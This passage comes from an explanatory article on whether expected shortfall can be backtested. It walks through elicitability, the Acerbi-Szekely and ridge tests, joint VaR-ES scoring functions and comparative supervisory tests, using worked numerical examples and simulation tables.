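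The trade press mostly dropped these qualifications. *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant* reported in 2013 that Paul Embrechts, a mathematician at ETH Zürich, thought the Basel Committee should stick with VaR because ES "cannot be properly back-tested". A later commentary on Risk.net, *Backtesting expected shortfall*, credits Gneiting with a proof that ES is, strictly speaking, not back-testable. Gneiting proved that ES is not elicitable, and it takes an additional argument to conclude that it cannot be back-tested.

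Practitioners also had an objection that did not rely on a theorem. In 2012 David Rowe, a risk consultant, argued that nobody knows the shape of the far tail and that banks never observe a realised ES to compare with the forecast.

A VaR forecast turns each day into a yes-or-no event with a known probability, but an ES forecast doesn't. In the example with 200 scenarios, where ES was 17 million, the five worst losses were 10, 12, 14, 18 and 31 million. Three of the five are below the forecast ES, so an exception with a loss of 12 million is no evidence that the forecast was too high, and one with a loss of 18 million is no evidence that it was too low. Only the average loss over many exceptions is very informative, and it depends heavily on the rarest of them. The scenario with the 31 million loss contributes 6.2 million of the 17 million. In 29% of years it doesn't occur, and then the exceptions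 average about 13.5 million and a correct forecast looks too high. The bank's model has to estimate the size and probability of that loss, and a year or two of data can hardly show that the estimates are wrong.

But no bank observes a true VaR either. Acerbi and Szekely (2017), in *General properties of backtestable statistics*, compare forecasting a statistic with betting on horses, and note that a bettor learns the winner after the race but a forecaster never learns the true VaR or ES. The Risk.net commentary likens checking ES against returns to comparing apples and oranges, but the same objection applies to VaR.

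A supervisor cannot learn even roughly where the true VaR is by counting exceptions. Suppose two banks both forecast a 99% VaR of 9 million. The first bank's losses exceed 9 million on 5% of days but exceed 9.01 million on only 1%, so its true VaR is 9.01 million and its forecast is off by about a tenth of a percent. The second bank's losses exceed 9 million on only 2% of days, but whenever they do, they are at least 900 million, so its true VaR is at least a hundred times its forecast. On the Basel Committee's figures, the first bank gets a red light in 80.5% of years and the second in only 3%. Acerbi and Szekely prove in general that even someone who knew the exact long-run frequency of exceptions would learn only whether the true VaR was above or below the forecast, not how far.

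So the lack of a realised value can't be what sets ES apart. Rowe's point about the unknown tail still stands, but it concerns how much data a test needs, and it also applies, though less severely, to VaR at a strict level. VaR differs from ES in having an identification function. If ES had one too, a supervisor could work with it even though no realised ES exists.

### A definition under which ES fails

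By 2017 the argument had gone on for several years without anyone having said exactly what "back-testable" meant. Acerbi and Szekely proposed a definition. A statistic is back-testable if there is a function Z(x, L) of the forecast x and the outcome L with these properties:

- Z uses nothing except the forecast of that statistic and the outcome.
- The expected value of Z is zero exactly when the forecast is correct.
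- The expected value of Z strictly increases with the forecast.

Such a Z is an identification function whose sign shows the direction of the error. A negative average means that the forecasts were too low and a positive one that they were too high. If two forecasts are both too low, the worse one gives Z an expected value further from zero. A supervisor who worries mainly about understated risk needs this information, and a scoring function doesn't provide it, because a forecast above the truth and one below it can have the same score.

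The usual identification functions for the mean and VaR meet all three conditions. (With VaR, a higher forecast makes exceptions rarer, which raises the function's expected value.) They are the only functions that do so for these two statistics, up to a constant factor, so on this definition the old practice of counting exceptions is the only back-test of VaR.

In the example with 200 scenarios, no loss lies between 9 and 10 million, so every VaR forecast in that range has the same probability of an exception and the same expected value of Z. Acerbi and Szekely therefore count even VaR as back-testable only for loss distributions without such gaps and without a jump at the VaR itself.

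The proof that a back-testable statistic must be elicitable builds a scoring function out of Z. Fix any starting point c and add up the values of Z from c to the forecast:

S(x, L) = ∫ Z(u, L) du, for u from c to x

The expected value of S at x is then the integral of the expected value of Z over the same range. The expected Z is negative below the true value and positive above it, so the expected score falls as x rises to the true value and increases beyond it. The expected score is therefore lowest only at the true value, which makes S strictly consistent.

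Integrating the slope recovers the scoring function, apart from terms that don't depend on the forecast. This gives half the squared error for the mean and the familiar score for VaR. Since every back-testable statistic is elicitable, a statistic that isn't elicitable can't be back-testable. This rules out ES and the variance.

The result does not depend on requiring a strict increase. Suppose only that the expected value of Z is zero exactly when the forecast is correct. The forecast 1 is correct for both F1 and F2, so the expected value of Z(1, L) is zero under each, and therefore also under their equal mixture. But the ES of the mixture is 1.25, so the forecast 1 is wrong there and the expected value should not be zero. ES therefore has no identification function, even without the strict increase.

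The argument therefore depends on the rule that Z may use only the forecast of the statistic and the outcome. There are decent reasons for this rule. A supervisor can always observe both, and if a test of ES also relies on the bank's VaR forecast, a rejection might be due to an error in either forecast. Testing VaR first doesn't remove the doubt because, as Acerbi and Szekely point out, passing a test rules out only large errors. The Risk.net commentary quotes Acerbi as saying in a podcast, "You can never write a test that is exclusively testing ES".

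The variance fails the definition of back-testability, as ES does, but forecasters have tested variance forecasts for decades without difficulty. They use a forecast of the mean, often simply zero, and moderate errors in that forecast have little effect on the test. Failing the definition therefore doesn't by itself show that ES can't be tested in practice. Acerbi and Szekely acknowledge the problem and use it as the starting point for ridge back-tests, which allow a second forecast whose errors have only a small effect in a known direction. They construct one for ES.

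The rule is also easy to relax in the coin example. If both forecasters had to state a VaR as well as an ES, their records would no longer look alike, because the one who saw the coin would say 1 on some mornings and 0 on others, while the other would have to choose without that information. The formal argument establishes that an ES number can't be tested without anything else from the model that produced it. Banks rarely have only the ES number, since a model has to compute VaR to find the tail before it can compute ES.

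### What people concluded from it

Some researchers concluded that regulators should choose a different measure. Ziegel recommended considering elicitability when choosing a risk measure, at least where evaluating the whole forecast distribution is not an option. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) argues that for a non-elicitable measure, comparing forecasting errors cannot show which of several forecasts is best. Its preferred measure is median shortfall, the median of the tail losses instead of their average. Emmer and colleagues were more cautious and referred to a "potential deficiency" of ES relative to VaR.

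*The shortfalls of expected shortfall* (2014), an introduction in *Risk* magazine, reports that regulators conceded that the Basel Committee's combination of ES for capital and VaR for back-tests looks odd. Acerbi and Szekely went further. They wrote that back-testability "is not a negotiable property" in financial regulation, and that the Committee should seriously reconsider its decision if nobody could back-test ES in any way.

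By contrast, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) chose VaR over ES for its capital standard for large international insurers, after consulting on the choice in December 2014. Acerbi and Szekely report that the absence of a back-test for ES was among the reasons. In comments that the IAIS published in 2016, the Bermuda Monetary Authority supported Tail-VaR, another name for ES, as the more robust measure, though it was willing to consider VaR. The IAIS adopted the finished standard on 5 December 2024 (HSF Kramer, *IAIS adopts group capital standard*, 2024).

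If back-testing helped decide the matter, it was a weak reason, because the VaR that insurers got can't be back-tested by counting exceptions either. A consultation question in IAIS's *Compiled Comments on Risk-based Global Insurance Capital Standard Version 1.0* (2016) gives the target as a 99.5% VaR over one year. A correct forecast at that level leads to one exception every 200 years on average. An insurer with a perfect model and 20 years of records would have a 90% chance of seeing no exceptions. If the true chance of an exception were four times what the model assumed, the insurer would still have a 67% chance of seeing none.

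Much of IAIS's *Risk-based Global Insurance Capital Standard Version 1.0* (2016) doesn't involve the insurer's own forecasts. Its standard method applies prescribed shocks. For mortality risk, for example, an insurer works out how much its net assets would shrink if death rates were 10% higher. The IAIS collected data from volunteer insurers to help judge whether 10% is the right shock, but there is no daily series of forecasts and losses for which VaR's advantage over ES would matter.

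## The case that elicitability is irrelevant to testing one model

Some people accepted Gneiting's proof but didn't think it mattered for back-testing. In a 2013 talk at Imperial College London titled "Expected Shortfall is not elicitable. So what?", Dirk Tasche, one of Emmer's co-authors, maintained that ES can be back-tested anyway. The next year Carlo Acerbi and Balazs Szekely, risk researchers at the financial data company MSCI, published three tests for ES in *Backtesting expected shortfall* (not the Risk.net commentary of the same title).

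### Ranking models and judging one

Acerbi and Szekely's main argument is that scoring functions are for choosing between models, whereas a supervisor has to decide whether a single model is good enough. Each bank submits one model, and each model covers a different portfolio. As the example with the 10 million loss showed, a supervisor can't tell from an average score whether a model is good enough.

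Rejecting a model when its average score is worse than it would be if the model were right can miss a wrong forecast, as Acerbi and Szekely showed in 2017. Suppose a model forecasts a mean loss of 0 with a standard deviation of 2, so its average squared error should be 4. If the true mean and standard deviation are both 1, the average squared error will be 1² + 1² = 2. The score is better than the model implies, even though the forecast of the mean is wrong, because the model also overstates the volatility.

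Supervisors test VaR by counting exceptions, without using its scoring function. This test is simple because VaR is a quantile, and Acerbi and Szekely argue that no other elicitable statistic allows one as simple. The mean, for example, is elicitable, but judging whether a total error of 20 million over a year is surprising requires knowing how widely the losses spread, which depends on the rest of the forecast distribution.

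Forecasters routinely test variance forecasts even though the variance isn't elicitable. Emmer and colleagues explain this with a property they call conditional elicitability. Once the mean is fixed, the variance is the average squared distance from it, and averages have scoring functions. Likewise, once VaR is fixed, ES is the average of the losses beyond it. Forecasters can therefore test ES in two steps, first the VaR and then the average, although Emmer and colleagues warn that judging the two separately may not lead to the best model overall.

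Tests of ES also existed before elicitability was discussed in finance. The 2000 version of McNeil and Frey's *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series* (1999) includes a test similar to the simplest of Acerbi and Szekely's. Kerkhof and Melenberg (2002) also tested ES in *Backtesting for Risk-Based Regulatory Capital*. Their 2004 article concluded that "contrary to common belief, ES is not harder to backtest than VaR", and that the ES test had considerably more power.

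Ziegel conceded that elicitability "is not important for the traditional approach to backtesting", but argued that it is crucial to what back-tests are meant to achieve.

In 2014 Acerbi and Szekely wrote that elicitability has "nothing to do with backtesting". That seems too strong, since the exception count comes from the slope of the VaR score. By 2017 they had also proved that any statistic back-testable under their strict definition must be elicitable. The two positions are compatible only because their ES tests also use a VaR forecast, which the strict definition does not allow.

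### Three tests for ES

The tests cover T days. Let I be 1 on a day with an exception and 0 on any other day, and let N be the number of exceptions. If the loss distribution has no lumps at VaR, ES is the average loss on the days when the loss exceeds VaR:

e = E[L | L > v]

If the forecasts are right, then, the loss on an exception day divided by that day's ES forecast has an expected value of 1. Z1, the simplest test, averages this ratio over the exceptions:

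Z1 = 1 − (1/N) × Σ (I × L / e)

The sum runs over all days, each with its own forecasts. The expected value of Z1 is zero if the forecasts are right and negative if the losses on exception days are larger than forecast. Dividing by the ES forecast puts calm days and volatile days on the same scale.

Z1 is insensitive to the number of exceptions. A bank with 50 exceptions in a year gets a Z1 of zero if its losses on those days average exactly the forecast ES. The test therefore makes sense only after a separate test of VaR. Sherif (2014), in *Expected shortfall*, quotes Acerbi as saying that it's tough to reach a decision when one of the two tests fails.

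Z2 combines the number and the size of the exceptions. The product I × L equals the loss on an exception day and zero on other days. Exceptions have probability α and an average loss of e, so the expected value of the product is α × e. Dividing by α × e and averaging over all T days gives

Z2 = 1 − Σ (I × L / e) / (T × α)

With T = 250 and α = 0.025, the denominator is 6.25, the expected number of exceptions. Suppose that a bank has 9 exceptions and that their losses average 1.1 times the ES forecast. Z2 is then 1 − 9.9/6.25 = −0.58. With 11 exceptions of the same average size, it is 1 − 12.1/6.25 = −0.94. A correct model gets a Z2 below about −0.7 in 5% of years, so the bank passes with 9 exceptions and fails with 11. With 10 exceptions the result depends on their size: Z2 is −0.60 if the losses average exactly the ES forecast, and −0.76 if they average 1.1 times as much. (Z1 is −0.1 whenever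 the average is 1.1, however many exceptions there are.)

Z3 uses the rank of each day's loss, which is the model's probability of a loss at least that large. If the model is right, the ranks behave like random draws spread evenly between 0 and 1. Z3 takes the smallest ranks, six of them for 250 days at α = 0.025. For each day, it finds the losses at those six ranks under that day's model and averages them, which gives one estimate of ES per day. If one of the ranks is 0.4%, for example, the test uses the loss that had a 0.4% probability of being exceeded under Monday's model, then does the same for Tuesday, and so on. Z3 divides each estimate by its expected value under a correct model, and subtracts the mean of these ratios from 1. The same method would work for any statistic that can be estimated from a sample.

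The null hypotheses are broader than "the ES forecasts are right":

| Test | Null hypothesis | Error it should detect |
|---|---|---|
| Z1 | The forecast distribution of losses beyond VaR is right every day | ES too low, VaR right |
| Z2 | The same | ES too low, VaR right or too low |
| Z3 | The whole forecast distribution is right every day | Large losses more likely than forecast, at every level |

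For Z1 and Z2 to have an expected value of zero, only the VaR and ES forecasts need to be right. But to judge whether a value of −0.58 is surprising, one also needs to know how much Z2 varies by chance, and that depends on the shape of the tail. Acerbi and Szekely therefore simulate it from the bank's own predictive distributions:

1. For each of the 250 days, draw a random loss from the distribution that the bank forecast for that day.
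2. Calculate the test statistic for this simulated year.
3. Repeat many thousands of times.
4. The p-value is the share of simulated years with a lower statistic than the real one.

If 8% of the simulated years have a Z2 below −0.58, the p-value is 8%, and a test at the 5% level doesn't reject the model. The bank has to store a distribution for every day, whereas a VaR back-test needs only one number a day. The tail of each distribution is enough for Z1 and Z2, because the simulation can first draw whether there is an exception, with probability α, and then its size. Acerbi and Szekely say this storage poses no technological challenge.

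For Z2, a supervisor can even do without the stored distributions, because the thresholds hardly depend on the shape of the tail unless it is extremely heavy. Acerbi and Szekely calculated them for Student t-distributions, which resemble the normal distribution but have heavier tails, especially when they have few degrees of freedom. The 5% threshold is −0.70 for a normal distribution, −0.74 with five degrees of freedom and −0.82 with three. The 0.01% threshold, which corresponds to the red zone of the traffic light, is −1.8 for a normal distribution and −2.0 with five degrees of freedom, but −4.4 with three, where the tails are extreme. Acerbi and Szekely propose fixed thresholds of −0.7 and −1.8, which would require a bank to record only the size of each exception and the ES forecast.

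The thresholds are stable because Z2 depends mostly on the number of exceptions. For normal losses, about 98% of the variance of Z2 under a correct model comes from how many exceptions occur, and about 2% from how large they are. The number of exceptions follows the binomial distribution whatever the tail looks like. This makes Z2 convenient, but also means Z2 can easily miss an error that affects only the size of the losses.

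### What the tests detect

Acerbi and Szekely compared the power of their tests with that of the standard count of exceptions at 99% VaR. The table shows some of their results for 250 days, where every test has about a 4% chance of a false alarm. The bank's forecast is always a t-distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, which is nearly normal. The second column shows how much the true ES exceeds the forecast.

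| True losses | ES error | Z1 | Z2 | Z3 | 99% VaR count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% larger than forecast at every level | 14% | – | 47.1% | 39.0% | 38.8% |
| 34% larger at every level | 34% | – | 97.4% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| 10 degrees of freedom, higher variance | 19% | – | 40.9% | 54.8% | 38.2% |
| 3 degrees of freedom, same variance | 23% | – | 12.3% | 49.1% | 12.0% |
| 3 degrees of freedom, same variance, shifted so that the 97.5% VaR is right | 29% | 70.3% | 19.6% | 59.8% | 20.7% |
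| 3 degrees of freedom, higher variance, shifted so that the 97.5% VaR is right | 62% | 91.7% | 38.5% | 79.5% | 33.6% |

Z2 works well when the model understates volatility, because losses then exceed VaR more often, but it works badly when only the shape of the tail is wrong. In the fourth row, exceptions average about 1.3 times the forecast ES, but they occur on only 2.1% of days instead of 2.5%. The two effects largely cancel, so the expected value of Z2 is about −0.12, far from the threshold. In the last row, the true ES is 62% above the forecast, but Z2 fails to detect the error in more than 60% of years, while Z1 detects it in more than 90%.

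Z3 is the best of the tests that apply in the fourth row, but it also has weaknesses. When the forecast is a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and the true losses are 21.9% larger at every level, Z3 has a power of 25.2%, compared with 37.4% for the VaR count and 51.8% for Z2.

Based on these results, Acerbi and Szekely recommended either Z1 with the usual VaR test or Z2 alone, with Z3 as a further check on the shape of the tail.

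The comparison probably favours Z2 a little. A test at the 97.5% level has two and a half times as many exceptions as one at the 99% level, whether or not it uses the size of the losses. Since Z2 is mainly a count at the 97.5% level, an ordinary VaR count at that level would have been a fairer comparison. Emmer and colleagues, who also think ES can be back-tested, concede that validating ES takes more data than validating VaR to the same degree of certainty.

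None of the three tests is designed to detect clusters of exceptions, which Acerbi and Szekely would leave to a visual check. If a supervisor uses simulated thresholds, a bank that forecasts a very heavy tail also gets more room for error. A model with three degrees of freedom would enter the red zone only at a Z2 of −4.4. Fixed thresholds remove this advantage.

A further difficulty is that the capital rules combine different time horizons for different risk factors. Acerbi told Sherif that no back-test of VaR or ES fits this framework, because the framework breaks the assumption that observations are independent over time.

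### Errors in the VaR forecast

Acerbi and Szekely, who invented Z2, raised the most serious objection to it in 2017. Z2 depends on the VaR forecast, which determines which days count as exceptions. They examined how a VaR error too small for a preliminary test to catch affects a test of ES, and found that Z2 suffers from "significant linear sensitivity". Doubling a small VaR error about doubles the resulting shift in Z2.

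If the VaR forecast is slightly too low, losses just above it wrongly count as exceptions, and each adds its full size to the sum in Z2. With a true VaR of 9 million and a forecast of 8.5 million, a loss of 8.7 million adds 8.7 million, although it exceeds the forecast by only 0.2 million. If the VaR forecast is too high, losses just below it drop out of the sum, and Z2 rises.

This suggests a remedy, which is to add only the part of the loss above VaR. A loss that barely counts as an exception then adds almost nothing, and it hardly matters on which side of the line it falls. Acerbi and Szekely (2016), in *Backtesting Risk Measures*, presented a test that does this, and in 2017 they named it the ridge back-test. For each day, it calculates

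R = α × (e − v) − max(L − v, 0)

This rearranges the formula that links ES to VaR. If both forecasts are right, the expected value of R is zero. As with Z2, a negative total indicates that the forecasts were too low.

To see what a VaR error does, let G(v) be the right-hand side of the linking formula for any threshold v, whether or not it is the true VaR:

G(v) = v + (1/α) × E[max(L − v, 0)]

G(v) equals the expected VaR score divided by α, plus the mean loss, which doesn't depend on v. The expected score is lowest at the true VaR, so G is also lowest there. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that this lowest value of G is the true ES.

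The expected value of R is α × (e − G(v)). Writing B(v) for the amount by which G(v) exceeds the true ES, this becomes

E[R] = α × (e − true ES − B(v))

B(v) is zero if the VaR forecast is right and can never be negative. An error in VaR in either direction can therefore only lower the expected value of R and make the ES forecast look too low, which is the prudent side for a supervisor worried about understated risk. And because G is flat at its lowest point, a small error in VaR has almost no effect. If the loss distribution is smooth around VaR, with density f there (the probability per unit of loss), the effect is approximately

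B(v) ≈ f / (2α) × (v − true VaR)²

Halving the VaR error cuts its effect to a quarter. The word "ridge" comes from the image of a mountain ridge, where a walker who strays to either side ends up lower.

The table compares the expected values of R and Z2 for losses with a standard normal distribution, where the true VaR at α = 0.025 is 1.96 and the true ES is 2.34. R is divided by α × e so that the two have the same scale.

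| Forecasts | Z2 | Ridge test |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0 | 0 |
| ES right, VaR 10% too low | −0.44 | −0.02 |
| ES right, VaR 10% too high | +0.33 | −0.02 |
| ES 10% too low, VaR right | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| ES 10% too low, VaR 5% too high | +0.09 | −0.12 |

In the second row, a bank with a perfect ES forecast has an expected Z2 that is already most of the way to the threshold of −0.7. In the last row, Z2 makes an ES forecast that is 10% too low look slightly too high. The ridge test gives nearly the same result whether or not the VaR is right. In similar examples at α = 0.05, Acerbi and Szekely found that only huge VaR errors would lead the ridge test to reject a correct ES forecast.

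Bugár (2019), in *A Breakthrough Idea in Risk Measure Validation*, calculated the effect of larger VaR errors at α = 0.025. When the error is between −30% and +20% of the forecast, B(v) stays below 10% of the true ES for three different t-distributions and reaches about 12% for the normal distribution. The smaller effect for heavy tails is convenient because VaR is hardest to estimate in those cases.

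### The variance and the coin

The usual test of a variance forecast works in the same way. The average squared distance from a point m is smallest when m is the mean, and its smallest value is the variance. The natural test compares the variance forecast s with the squared distance of the outcome from a forecast m of the mean:

s − (L − m)²

A variance forecast v can be tested with the statistic v − (x − m)², where x is the realised loss and m is the forecast mean. The expected value of this statistic is the error in the variance forecast minus (m − true mean)². Suppose daily losses have a standard deviation of 1% and a mean of 0.05%, and a forecaster assumes a mean of zero. The squared error in the mean is 0.05² = 0.0025, compared with a variance of 1, so the test is off by 0.25% of the variance and a crude guess at the mean is good enough. The variance and ES are each the minimum expected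 value of a scoring function, up to a constant factor and terms that don't depend on the forecast. The minimum is reached at the mean for the variance and at VaR for ES, and both the mean and VaR are elicitable. Any statistic of this kind has a ridge back-test.

The ridge test also gives the right answer in the coin example, where pooling the losses made a perfect forecaster's ES forecasts look 20% too low. The forecaster who sees the coin reports an ES of 1 every morning, with a VaR of 1 for F1 and 0 for F2. With α = 0.5, R on an F1 day is 0.5 × (1 − 1) − 0 = 0. On an F2 day it is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 otherwise, which averages zero. The expected total is therefore zero, as it should be.

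The forecaster who doesn't see the coin and still reports an ES of 1 must now report a VaR too. With a VaR of 1 every day, R averages −0.125, and with a VaR of 0 it averages −0.25. No other choice does better than −0.125, because the true ES of the mixture is 1.25 and 0.5 × (1 − 1.25) = −0.125. After 200 days this forecaster's total is around −25 or worse, while the forecaster who sees the coin has a total near zero. (Reporting an ES of 1.25 and a VaR of 1 would also give an expected value of zero, and rightly so, since that forecast is correct for someone who can't see the coin.)

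The ridge test's error always goes in the same direction, which is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to detect overstated risk. For example, an ES forecast that is 2% too high looks almost exactly right when combined with a VaR forecast that is 10% too low. Acerbi and Szekely point out that this direction is built into ES and that no ridge test errs in the opposite direction. *The minimally biased backtest for ES* describes some sensitivity to VaR errors as unavoidable in any ES test, and claims only to have minimised it.

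The test also lacks the convenient fixed thresholds of Z2. R depends on how far losses go beyond VaR, so its variation depends heavily on the tail. Under a correct model, the average of R over 250 days, divided by α × e as in the table, has a standard deviation of about 0.09 for normal losses but 0.26 for the 200 scenarios with the 31 million loss. No single threshold suits both, so the bank has to store its forecast tails and the supervisor has to simulate the p-value.

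### The size of the error

Acerbi and Szekely call a back-test sharp if its expected value depends only on the forecast and the true value of the statistic, and falls as the true value rises. With a sharp test, a supervisor who knew the test's expected value could work out the true value of the statistic. The test of the mean is sharp because the expected value of x − L is the forecast minus the true mean.

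The VaR test is not sharp, as we saw in the example of the two banks with a VaR forecast of 9 million. It would be sharp only if one could rank all possible loss distributions so that each had larger losses than the one before at every level. Real trading books don't fit such a ranking, since one book can have more frequent small losses while another has rarer, larger ones.

The ridge test is sharp except for the small term B(v). Dividing the expected value of R by α gives the ES forecast minus the true ES, minus B(v), in units of money. This led Acerbi and Szekely to define a "realised ES", which Bugár describes as the feature that finally allows a like-for-like comparison of forecast and outcome. It is the average over all days of

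v + (1/α) × max(L − v, 0)

Suppose a bank forecasts a VaR of 9 million and an ES of 17 million every day for 250 days, and has six exceptions with losses of 10, 12, 12, 14, 14 and 18 million. The excesses over VaR total 26 million. Dividing by 6.25, the expected number of exceptions, gives 4.16 million, so the realised ES is 13.16 million and the forecast looks 3.84 million too high. A VaR back-test of the same year would show only six exceptions against the 6.25 expected.

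The 2019 Risk.net commentary *Backtesting expected shortfall* reported that the Bank of Italy's risk team was trying the test on the central bank's own portfolio and that its feedback was "so far very positive". The commentary suggests that a bank could use the measured error to adjust its model.

A bank should be careful about doing that after one year. Sharpness is a property of the expected value, and the realised ES of a single year can be far from it. If the 200 scenarios are exactly right, the true ES is 17 million, but the realised ES over 250 days has a standard deviation of about 4.4 million. Even a perfect forecaster should therefore expect apparent errors as large as the 3.84 million in the example.

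## The case for comparing models instead of passing or failing one

A ridge test can show that a bank's ES forecasts are too low, but it can't show whether a better model was available. In *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) accept that testing one model doesn't require elicitability, but they object to how supervisors use the result. An absolute back-test, such as the exception count, tests whether one model's forecasts are correct. If the model fails, the bank has to use the regulator's standardised approach, which might have failed the same test or even done worse. If the model passes, the bank has no reason to look for a more accurate one.

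A comparative back-test checks whether a model's forecasts are better or worse than those of a reference model for the same portfolio. This requires a scoring function. Expected shortfall (ES) has none on its own, but value at risk (VaR) and ES have one as a pair.

### A joint score for VaR and ES

VaR and ES are jointly elicitable, meaning that some scoring function of both forecasts has its lowest expected value exactly when both are right. There is a large family of such functions. Nolde and Ziegel recommend this one for regulators:

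S(v, e, L) = max(L − v, 0) / e + α × v / e + α × (ln e − 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the ES forecast e has to be positive. Each term has its own job:

- The first applies only on days with an exception. It is the excess over VaR, measured as a share of the ES forecast.
- The second charges for a high VaR forecast every day. Without it, a bank could avoid exceptions for free by forecasting an enormous VaR.
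- The third charges for a high ES forecast. Without it, a bank could shrink the other two by forecasting an enormous ES.

The forecast from the 200 scenarios has a VaR of 9 million and an ES of 17 million. For a loss of 14 million, the first term is 5/17 = 0.294, the second is 0.025 × 9/17 = 0.013, and the third is 0.025 × (2.833 − 1) = 0.046, so the score is 0.353. On a day without an exception, the first term is zero and the score is 0.059.

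A rival model with the same VaR but an ES of 13 million scores 0.441 on the day of the 14 million loss and 0.056 on a quiet day. It does slightly better on most days and much worse on a few.

The ridge test's function G(v), which is lowest at the true VaR, shows why honest forecasts minimise the expected score. The expected score is

E[S] = α × (G(v) / e + ln e − 1)

Whatever the ES forecast, this is lowest when G(v) is lowest, so the best VaR forecast is the true VaR. G(v) then equals the true ES. The slope of the bracket in e is (e − G(v)) / e², which is zero when e equals the true ES, negative below it and positive above it. (The argument needs VaR to be a single number. If there is a gap in the loss distribution at VaR, every value in the gap scores equally well.)

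The joint score is closely related to the ridge test. The slope of the score in e is R / e², where R is the daily ridge statistic, and the slope in v is the VaR identification function divided by e. The link between scoring functions and identification functions therefore holds for VaR and ES as a pair, even though ES alone has neither kind of function.

Acerbi and Szekely proposed a joint score in 2014, but it works only if ES is always less than some fixed multiple of VaR. A desk that sells disaster insurance can have a VaR of zero and an ES of 17 million, which breaks any limit of this kind. The newer family of scores doesn't have this restriction. With it, analysts can now also fit a model of VaR and ES together by minimising the joint score on past data, much as quantile regression does for VaR.

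### The comparative test

Each day the supervisor computes the joint score of the bank's forecasts and that of the reference model's, and subtracts the second from the first. A negative difference favours the bank. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

T = average difference / (σ / √n)

Here n is the number of days and σ estimates how much the daily differences vary, adjusted if necessary for dependence between days. Diebold and Mariano introduced this kind of test in 1995. If the two models are equally good and the record is long, T is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond 1.64 in a given direction has a probability of about 5%.

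Suppose the bank forecasts an ES of 17 million every day, the reference model forecasts 13 million, and both forecast a VaR of 9 million. In the year with six exceptions of 10, 12, 12, 14, 14 and 18 million, the bank's average score is 0.0652 and the reference model's is 0.0644. The standard error of the difference is 0.0009, so T is about 0.9. The reference model looks slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the worst loss had been 31 million instead of 18 million, T would have been −0.1, and the bank would have looked very slightly better.

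### Who has to prove what

A supervisor can start from the null hypothesis that the bank's model is at least as good as the reference model, or from the null that it is at most as good. Both tests use the same statistic T, but when the evidence is too weak to reject the null, the first favors the bank's model and the second favors the reference model.

| T | "At least as good" | "At most as good" | Zone |
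|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1.64 | Keep | Reject | Green |
| −1.64 to 1.64 | Keep | Keep | Amber |
| Above 1.64 | Reject | Keep | Red |

Under the "at least as good" hypothesis, the bank keeps its model unless the supervisor can show that it is worse, much as a model passes under the present rules until exceptions accumulate. Under the "at most as good" hypothesis, the bank has to show that its model is better. The two hypotheses lead to the same decision in the green and red zones and to opposite decisions in the amber zone.

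Fissler and colleagues compare the stricter version to drug approval. In a trial meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, careless conduct can help the new drug pass by blurring the difference between them. Carelessness doesn't help in this way when the trial has to show that the new drug is better. Similarly, a bank that has to prove its model is better gains nothing from a short or noisy record.

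The zones look like the Basel traffic light, but green here means that the bank has produced evidence for its model, whereas in the Basel scheme it means that the supervisor has found little evidence against it. In the comparative scheme, a model that is no better than the reference has at most about a 5% chance of a green result, a limit that an absolute test does not guarantee.

### A crude model that passes

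Fissler and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulation of 250 days, repeated 10,000 times. Each day's expected loss m is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the day's loss is normal with mean m and standard deviation 1. An informed forecaster knows m each morning and reports an ES of m + 2.34. A crude forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of losses and reports an ES of 3.31 every day.

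In Scenario A the bank uses the informed model and the reference is the crude one. Scenario B swaps them. The simulation applies four tests: the Basel exception count at 99% VaR; Costanzino and Curran's absolute test of ES, which covers the whole tail beyond VaR; a comparative test of VaR; and a comparative test of VaR and ES together. The table gives the percentage of years in each zone. The Scenario B figures come from Ziegel's 2017 slides.

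| Test | A: green | A: amber | A: red | B: green | B: amber | B: red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, 99% VaR | 89.35 | 10.65 | 0.00 | 89.33 | 10.67 | 0.00 |
| Absolute, 97.5% ES | 93.62 | 6.36 | 0.02 | 93.80 | 6.18 | 0.02 |
| Comparative, 99% VaR | 88.23 | 11.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.77 | 88.23 |
| Comparative, 97.5% VaR and ES | 87.22 | 12.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12.78 | 87.22 |

All four tests usually accept the informed model. The absolute tests accept the crude model just as often, while the comparative tests almost always put it in the red zone. (The comparative rows for Scenario B mirror those for Scenario A because swapping the two models only changes the sign of T.)

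The absolute tests are working correctly. Given what the crude forecaster knows, 3.31 is the correct ES, and losses exceed the crude VaR on exactly the right share of days, without clustering. But on about one day in six, when m is above 0.97, the true ES is higher than 3.31, and the bank is most likely to lose money on those days. On an average day the crude ES is 41% too high, so the bank also holds more capital than it needs.

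In the coin example, the ridge test also can't distinguish the forecaster who saw the coin from one who didn't see it but correctly reported an ES of 1.25. The joint score can distinguish them, because at α = 0.5 its expected value is 0 for the forecaster who saw the coin and 0.11 for the other.

A correct forecaster's expected score is α × ln(ES), and the ES of a mixture is at least the average of the separate ES values. So a correct forecaster who can tell the days apart never has a higher expected score than one who can't. Nolde and Ziegel cite a theorem by Holzmann and Eulert that gives the same result for every consistent scoring function.

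The simulation demonstrates the principle but exaggerates the practical benefit, because half of the variance in its daily losses is predictable each morning. Real banks cannot forecast their daily profits nearly that well.

### A more realistic contest

Nolde and Ziegel simulated losses whose volatility rises after large moves and whose shocks are skewed and heavy-tailed. They compared a forecaster who knew the process exactly with nine who estimated it from the previous 500 days. The nine combined three assumptions about the shocks (normal, Student t or skewed t) with three ways of estimating the tail. The table shows five of the ten forecasters over 5,000 days, with the result of an absolute test of VaR and ES together and the average joint score divided by α.

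| Forecaster | Average ES forecast | p-value, absolute test | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the process | 1.297 | 0.131 | 0.189 |
| Skewed t throughout | 1.287 | 0.695 | 0.220 |
| Normal, tail from past shocks | 1.218 | 0.653 | 0.245 |
| Student t throughout | 1.781 | 0.000 | 0.285 |
| Normal throughout | 0.863 | 0.000 | 0.397 |

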